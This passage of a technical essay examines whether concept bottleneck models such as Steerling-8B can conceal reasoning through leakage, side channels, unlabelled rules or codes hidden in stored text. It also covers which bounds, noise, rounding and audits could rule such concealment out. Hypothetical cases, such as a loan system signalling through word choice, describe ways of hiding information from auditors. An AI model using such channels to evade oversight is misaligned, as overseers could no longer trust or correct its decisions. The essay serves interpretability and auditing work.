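The strongest version of this worry doesn't apply to the output layer, because each active concept is a term in the score, so changing the concept changes the score. But leakage could still let a concept affect the output for reasons its label doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues substitute correct labels during training partly to reduce this danger, but by the end of the second stage the model uses only its own activations.

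A commenter on Hacker News argued that explaining individual tokens without a framework for how the model reasons amounts to explaining "shadows on the wall". Guide Labs' chief executive, posting as adebayoj, mostly agreed but replied that Steerling-8B does more, because it can identify the concept responsible for a passage and the training data that caused it. The later paper claims only that the model retrieves similar training examples, without establishing that they caused the output. The reply also doesn't answer the main objection, because knowing which concept was responsible doesn't reveal how the transformer arrived at that concept.

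Knowing what a model represents may not be enough to correct its errors. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B and an ordinary language model, and reports that interpretability methods failed to fix errors even when the internal representations were nearly perfect. The paper describes all 33,732 of Steerling-8B's known concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues classify only about 8% of them under medicine.

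### Honest inputs and an unlabelled rule

A system can also conceal its reasoning when nothing bypasses the labelled coordinates. The coordinates make up the system's state, but their labels do not describe the rule that turns that state into a decision.

Suppose a lender's scorer receives two facts about each applicant and displays both. Let x be 1 if the applicant's income is low and 0 otherwise, and let z be 1 if the postcode is in the north of the city and 0 otherwise. The scorer computes

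score = 700 − 40x − 150 × ReLU(x + z − 1)

and refuses anyone below 600. The last term is 150 when both facts are true and zero otherwise.

| Income | Postcode | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not low | Elsewhere | 700 | Approve |
| Not low | North | 700 | Approve |
| Low | Elsewhere | 660 | Approve |
| Low | North | 510 | Refuse |

Both coordinates meet the first five premises. Each has one meaning and a correct label, carries no other information, shares no code with the other, and has a value determined by the applicant's situation. An auditor who looks up a refused applicant sees "low income, north" and finds that both are true. But the reasoning is in the weights, which the display doesn't show, so the display would look the same under a rule that refuses everyone with a low income or one that refuses everyone in the north.

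The auditor can find the rule for two yes-or-no inputs by testing all four cases. Thirty such inputs give more than a billion cases, so random testing would almost certainly miss a penalty that applies to only one of them. The auditor would have to examine the weights, which in a large network may be no easier to read than its internal state.

A linear rule is much easier to check. If the score is 700 − 40x − 30z, a northern postcode lowers the score by 30 points whatever the applicant's income. A linear score cannot include a penalty that applies only to one combination of inputs, because each input changes the score by the same amount in every case. The final decision can still depend on a combination. With a score of 700 − 60x − 60z and the same cut-off of 600, only low-income applicants in the north fall below it. But anyone who can see the three numbers and the cut-off can work this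 out. A linear rule with 30 inputs has only 31 numbers to read, however many combinations the inputs allow.

The rule also has to be short. A linear rule with 33,732 weights could take 0.3 points from an applicant for each of 500 minor facts, a total of 150 points, without any single weight attracting attention. Even with a short rule, a reader would still need to know other facts to understand why a weight has its value, such as that people of one ethnic group mostly live in the north of the city.

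Steerling-8B's output layer is linear and uses at most 160 active concepts, so its calculation for one token is fairly short. But the transformer before it is not linear. Suppose a model with this design read loan applications as text, and its transformer applied the 150-point penalty. The concept module might show that "credit risk" contributed strongly to the word "refuse". The label could be correct and the contribution exact without showing the rule about income and postcode, which the transformer applied when it computed the activation.

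### What an auditor would have to inspect

In Steerling-8B, the largest gap in what the labelled coordinates cover is the earlier layers, because the concept module reads only the hidden state at the end of the transformer. Before that, attention lets the calculation at one position in the text draw on the internal states of others. A fact can therefore pass from an early word to a later one without going through the concept module.

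Steering experiments suggest that labels from the output layer may not apply inside the transformer. Madsen and colleagues added concept directions to hidden states in earlier layers and checked whether the module detected those concepts. After the main training run, about a third of the 72 concepts they tested never activated, however strong the addition. The researchers attribute this to the model never having met such additions in training, and further training with them improved the results. But the failures are also consistent with earlier layers representing the same topics along different directions. To rule out concealed reasoning in these layers, an auditor would have to examine the states and weights of all 32 layers and explain how they produce each activation.

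For residual channels, the auditor needs a complete list of the connections into the output layer. In Steerling-8B, these include the residual and the unknown concepts. The auditor could remove every unlabelled connection and check whether the output stays the same, but would have to show this for every input, not just on average across a benchmark. A low leakage score is not enough, because Skirzyński and colleagues measured a score of 0.0017 in a model that predicts from the image instead of from its concepts.

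Outputs that the system later rereads can also carry information outside the labelled coordinates. Steerling-8B rereads its partly written block on every pass and determines which position to fill next. When half of the block's 64 positions are filled, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible patterns of filled and empty positions, so the pattern alone could carry at most about 60 bits to the next pass, in addition to any information in the choice of words. Nobody has shown that the model uses this capacity.

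A system can also hide information in text that it stores and reads much later. A loan system might write "the applicant was courteous" in one customer's file and "the applicant was polite" in another's, then treat the two customers differently a month later. Checking the concepts behind each sentence would not reveal that the word choice is a code. An auditor would have to list everything the system can write and later read, including conversations, files and messages to other programs. They could then paraphrase the stored text and test whether later decisions change, but they would also need to inspect how the system selects which facts to write down.

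## Constraints that limit hidden information and what they cost

A label describes what a coordinate means, but it doesn't limit what else the coordinate can carry. A designer who wants to guarantee that no information is hidden must also limit how much the coordinates can vary once the concepts are known. This limit covers only the labelled stage, so the designer must still close any side channels and keep the rule that follows that stage readable.

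### Bounding the variation in the coordinates

Every number in a computer takes one of finitely many values. For discrete coordinates like these, two inequalities limit the hidden information:

I(Z; X | C) ≤ H(Z | C) ≤ H(Z₁ | C₁) + H(Z₂ | C₂) + … + H(Zₖ | Cₖ).

Z is the list of coordinates, X is the input and C is the list of true concept values. The left side measures how much a reader who already knows every concept value can learn about the input from the coordinates. It equals H(Z | C) − H(Z | X, C), and the second term is never negative, so it can't exceed H(Z | C). The second inequality holds because knowing the other concepts and coordinates can't increase the average uncertainty about any one coordinate.

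Suppose an x-ray network has two coordinates. Among patients with the same answer for bone spurs, the first coordinate takes four values equally often, which is 2 bits of variation. Among patients with the same answer for joint space narrowing, the second coordinate takes one value 90% of the time and another value 10% of the time, which is 0.47 bits. Together, the coordinates can carry at most 2.47 bits of hidden information about the x-ray, less than the 2.58 bits needed to tell six equally likely scanners apart without errors.

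This bound also covers the joint code in which two coordinates shared a coin toss. Each coordinate had zero surplus but varied by one bit among patients with the same condition, so the bound is 2 bits, more than the one bit hidden in the two together. A designer who limits variation instead of surplus therefore doesn't have to assume that the network is deterministic. The limit also applies to messages that no efficient test could detect, because it restricts how much information any message can carry.

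The bound also counts harmless variation, such as rounding errors. A designer can lower it without measuring anything by limiting how many values a coordinate can take, because a coordinate with n possible values contributes at most log₂ n bits.

### Rounding coordinates to yes or no

Hard concepts are the simplest application of this idea. A coordinate that can only be 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, including the information in its label.

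In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared soft and hard models on the bird photographs. They counted a model's concepts as right only if all 112 were right at once.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, both stages trained together (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, stages trained independently | 48.1% | 72.8% |
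| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model predicts the concepts one at a time and uses its earlier predictions to make later ones, so it can learn, for example, that an animal with fur doesn't have scales. It was nearly as accurate as the leaky model in the first row. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, because the hard models also trained for longer and had a more flexible final stage. But when the researchers supplied the true concepts, the hard models improved, while soft models whose final stage had learned from predicted concepts got worse.

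The hard models in this experiment can carry more than one bit per concept, because they average predictions over many sampled sets of yes-or-no values, like the main model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*. With 200 sets, a concept can be "yes" in 0 to 200 of them, which allows up to 7.7 bits. Training the final stage only on true concepts kept it from learning a code in these counts; the rounding did not.

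The limits on each coordinate also add up, so a bottleneck with many coordinates may still let through a lot of information. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a related result for continuous coordinates. If the classes are linearly separable in an image representation, even randomly chosen concepts will very probably keep them separable when there are enough concepts relative to the representation's dimension.

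### Adding noise

Some concepts, such as temperature, need more than two values. Random noise can limit what their coordinates carry. Suppose a coordinate's average squared value is at most P, and an independent device adds bell-curve noise with variance N. By a classical result in information theory, the noisy coordinate reveals at most

½ log₂(1 + P/N)

bits about the input, whatever the network does. P/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. The limit is half a bit at a ratio of 1, one bit at a ratio of 3 and two bits at a ratio of 15.

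Noise also obscures the concept itself. If a coordinate is +1 for patients with bone spurs and −1 for the others, noise with a variance of 1 gives it the wrong sign about 16% of the time. Using +3 and −3 reduces this to about 0.1%, but raises the signal-to-noise ratio to 9 and the limit to 1.66 bits per coordinate. If half the patients have bone spurs, the label accounts for almost one of those bits, which leaves about 0.7 bits for other information, or roughly 75 bits over 112 such coordinates.

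The network must not be able to get around the limit. Multiplying its values by ten would raise the signal-to-noise power ratio a hundredfold, so an engineer has to clip or rescale the coordinates in a step the network can't control. The noise has to be independent for each coordinate, and later stages must not receive several noisy copies of the same state, because they could average the noise away.

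### Penalising what the concept does not predict

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training pushes each coordinate to contain everything about its concept but does nothing to keep other information out. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty for the rest. Training maximises

task score + β Σⱼ (score for concept j) − γ Σⱼ D(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ)).

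The scores are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the right answers, and β and γ are weights. D is the relative entropy between p, the distribution of the noisy coordinate for a particular input, and q, a distribution that depends only on the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, q is a bell curve centred on +3 or −3. Both distributions have a variance of 1, so D is half the squared distance between their centres. If the network puts a coordinate at 2.5 instead of 3, D is 0.125 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.18 bits.

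The average penalty is never smaller than I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the surplus that the third premise requires to be zero. The surplus is the average relative entropy between p and the coordinate's actual distribution for that concept, and replacing that distribution with any other q can only increase the average. A penalty of zero would therefore guarantee a surplus of zero. The proof applies to the noisy coordinate, so if engineers switched off the noise after training, a later stage could distinguish 2.5 from 3 exactly.

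Almudévar and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets, leaving some facts that help with the task out of the concept list. They trained one classifier to predict these facts from the true concepts alone, and another from the true concepts and the model's coordinates. The difference between their results shows how much the coordinates reduce uncertainty about the omitted facts. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with a minimal one at the strongest penalty.

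| Dataset | Uncertainty removed, ordinary | Uncertainty removed, minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (artificial objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

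On the two artificial datasets, the penalty removed all the leakage the researchers could measure. Accuracy collapsed because the concepts contain little information about the object's shape, which the model had to predict. The ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy had therefore depended on information outside the concepts.

A milder penalty on Shapes3D shows how a leakage score can mislead. The coordinates removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the omitted facts, the colours of the floor and wall. Yet the model still identified every shape, although the concepts alone allow only about 30% accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the coordinates carried the shape itself, which the score did not measure.

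Even the strongest penalty barely reduced the leakage on the everyday photographs. One possible reason is that the model got about 15% of the concept values wrong. With 64 concepts, these mistakes alone could carry up to about 39 bits under the entropy bound. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the leakage remains difficult on varied images and suggest that doing so depends on the capacity of the underlying network.

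The penalty was more effective against information the task did not need. In Shapes3D, the ordinary bottleneck's coordinates removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about object orientation, which was irrelevant to the prediction. The minimal model's coordinates removed none of it at any of the three penalty strengths.

Almudévar and colleagues also measured the coordinates of an autoregressive hard model before rounding. On MPI3D, these removed 28.2% of the uncertainty about the omitted facts, about as much as an ordinary bottleneck's coordinates did. A hard model therefore limits hidden information only if no later stage can access the unrounded coordinates.

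### Replacing coordinates with standard values

A designer can remove the remaining information by taking the coordinate values out of the network's control. Suppose a radiologist examines each x-ray without seeing the network's answers and marks each concept as present or absent by overwriting its coordinate with 1 or 0. If the radiologist is always right, the true concepts determine every coordinate, so H(Z | C) is zero. The network's confidence and its pattern of mistakes no longer reach the final stage.

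The check has to be independent of the network. A radiologist who corrected only the values that looked wrong would let the network influence which mistakes remained. A second network could do the checking, but if the two were trained together, it might learn to preserve the first network's code.

Researchers usually make this replacement only as a test, as in *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Using it as a permanent safeguard would defeat much of the model's purpose. Skirzyński and colleagues measure the work a model saves as the share of cases it handles automatically, minus the average share of concepts a person must check. If a person checks every concept in every case, this figure can't be higher than zero.

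### When the concepts do not determine the answer

A strict bottleneck loses accuracy whenever the input contains useful information that the concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues measure this with a completeness score,

I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X),

where Y is the correct answer. The score is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts supply. In the earlier task that asked whether at least two of three independent concepts were true, a list of two concepts supplies half a bit about the answer. An input that reveals all three supplies one bit, so the score is 0.5, which corresponds to the 75% limit on accuracy in that task.

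This loss of accuracy does not show up on the standard bird benchmark, because its preparation gives every bird of a species the same concept values by majority vote. If most ravens have black wings, every raven gets that label. The 112 true values therefore identify the species exactly. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) made the task harder by keeping only 22 of the concepts. A model with minimal leakage, whose final stage had learned from true concepts, then identified 47.61% of the birds, compared with 73.31% for a model with 500 additional unlabelled coordinates.

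When Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of concepts, models that limited leakage were also more sensitive to the change. Havasi and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they trained on fewer groups of bird concepts. Their hard model was less accurate than a soft one, and adding a side channel of 100 unlabelled yes-or-no coordinates closed the gap. When they stopped using the side channel for predictions, accuracy fell back to that of a hard model without one.

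High accuracy from an incomplete list of concepts can be a warning sign of hidden information. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used eight broad clothing categories to predict more specific ones. The category "tops", for example, covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so it can't distinguish between them. A classifier given the true categories reached 60% accuracy, but a standard concept bottleneck reached about 91%. As the researchers replaced the bottleneck's predicted categories with the true ones, its accuracy fell to the classifier's level.

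Kalampalikis and colleagues removed the excess accuracy by restricting the connections so that each type of clothing could draw only on its relevant categories. Accuracy then fell to about 57%. This shows the restricted model no longer gained accuracy from leakage. However, its coordinates were still soft and could hold information that did not raise the score.

### Finding out which concepts are missing

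Adding the missing concepts would reduce the loss in performance without opening a side channel, but a designer first has to discover that the list is incomplete. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for contradictions between the concepts people chose and the features a network learned on its own.

They illustrate the idea with someone who believes the Earth is flat. This person describes locations by their distances from the North and South Poles and expects one distance to rise as the other falls. On a round Earth, going deeper underground shortens both distances, so depth is negatively related to each. That would suggest the two distances rise and fall together, but they usually move in opposite directions. The researchers call this contradiction "frustration", and it points to depth as a missing concept.

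The method compares candidate features from a sparse autoencoder with the known concepts, giving most weight to directions that affect the network's answer in uncertain cases. One test task was to detect sarcastic headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts. Another was to distinguish gulls from terns by white upperparts and a gull-like shape. Adding a third concept, sentiment intensity for the headlines and a solid wing pattern for the birds, reduced the frustration between the first two. The evidence is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.0488 in both tests.

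For a simplified model with bell-curve variables and linear relationships, they also derived the best accuracy that the known concepts allow:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √(S/U).

S is the variation in the underlying score that the known concepts can predict, and U is the variation they can't predict, including random error. If S and U are equal, a model that uses only those concepts can be at most 75% accurate. If S is nine times as large as U, the limit is about 90%. Restricting a model to known concepts can therefore lose many correct answers even when the concepts predict most of the variation in the score.

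The method can reveal some missing concepts, but an absence of frustration doesn't show that the list is complete. In the researchers' flat-Earth comparison, depth has no relationship with either distance, so it creates no contradiction. But depth still affected the answer to their task, which was to judge whether buried treasure lay within a certain distance.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete and people are unlikely to accept large losses in accuracy. The paper proposes two conditions under which leakage is benign. Let R be the part of the representation that holds information beyond the concepts. The first condition, sufficiency, is

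I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

which means that R keeps all the information about the answer that the concepts miss. The second, localisation, requires the useful information about each concept to sit in a known part of the representation. A person can then correct the concept by changing that part without destroying the rest.

Espinosa Zarlenga encouraged both conditions by adding a term to the training objective that penalises wrong answers after the true concepts have replaced the predicted ones. Without this term, corrections hardly affected the bird model with 500 unlabelled coordinates, but with it they improved the model's accuracy. The model trained with the term also predicted the concepts almost as well as the model with minimal leakage, with an AUC of 93.65% compared with 93.90%.

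The two models also used the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's final stage. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two minimal-leakage models trained from different random starting values shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the extra term shared only 2.01 with the minimal-leakage model.

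These experiments show that a model can leak information and still be correctable, and that a strict bottleneck may greatly reduce performance. But accuracy and correctability are the wrong tests for ruling out concealment.

In the x-ray example, the images come from two hospitals, and one sees sicker patients. Knowing which scanner took an image therefore helps predict the severity of arthritis, but no concept covers the scanner. Sufficiency then requires R to keep information about it. A doctor could still correct the value for bone spurs, and the prediction would respond sensibly. The model could therefore meet both conditions for benign leakage while basing part of every prediction on a hidden variable.

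Comparing the largest weights doesn't rule this out either, because 500 unlabelled coordinates with small weights can together outweigh the five highest-weighted concepts.

A related objection is that when the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the concepts in such a model don't cover everything that determines the correct answer, but the model's final stage still bases its prediction only on them. If the model gets a bird wrong because the list omits beak shape, an auditor can see which concepts led to the mistake. With a leaky model, the auditor can't tell how much of a prediction, correct or not, came from the concepts. The paper accepts that concerns about models learning misleading shortcuts are legitimate but sets them aside as a general problem with neural networks, and it doesn't claim to settle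 the safety question.

A designer could instead allow a side channel of limited size. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an unconstrained side channel as inscrutable and prone to leakage. The paper's model normally has 20 unlabelled coordinates, each sampled as yes or no. It also learns how these coordinates vary with the concepts, so correcting a concept can update them. The paper reports that the model is more accurate than competing models when the list of concepts is incomplete, and that corrections remain effective.

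The side channel can carry at most 20 bits in any one draw. That is far less than 500 continuous coordinates can carry, but it is enough to distinguish about a million cases. A small side channel may be acceptable to someone who wants to limit hidden information, but a single bit is enough to switch a decision from "approve" to "refuse".

### From an average to every input

Leakage scores and the entropy bound both describe averages over a set of inputs. Suppose a coordinate takes its standard value on all but one input in 10,000, and on that one it takes any of 1,024 values with equal probability. Its average variation is about 0.0025 bits, but on the rare input it can carry a ten-bit message. A random test set of 5,794 images, the size of the bird benchmark's, would contain no such input about 56% of the time.

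Training reduces the penalty in a minimal concept bottleneck only on average and only on the available inputs, so the network could still put a coordinate far from +3 or −3 on an unfamiliar x-ray. Engineers can instead build limits into the program that hold for every input. If the program rounds a coordinate to 0 or 1 before anything else can read it, no input can produce a third value. Clipping a coordinate and then adding independent noise limits how much information it can carry, whatever the mix of inputs.

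Proving that a learned network never leaks is much harder than finding a leak. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) studies this difference in language models whose outputs might reveal information. One leaking prompt proves that a network leaks, but a certificate has to cover every allowed prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. An auditor can't test them all, and would need a mathematical proof about the network or a built-in limit that makes the search unnecessary.

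Rounding and noise limit how much hidden information the coordinates can carry, but some capacity remains. Replacing every coordinate with a standard value can remove that capacity, but a guarantee for every input then requires whoever checks the concepts to be right every time.
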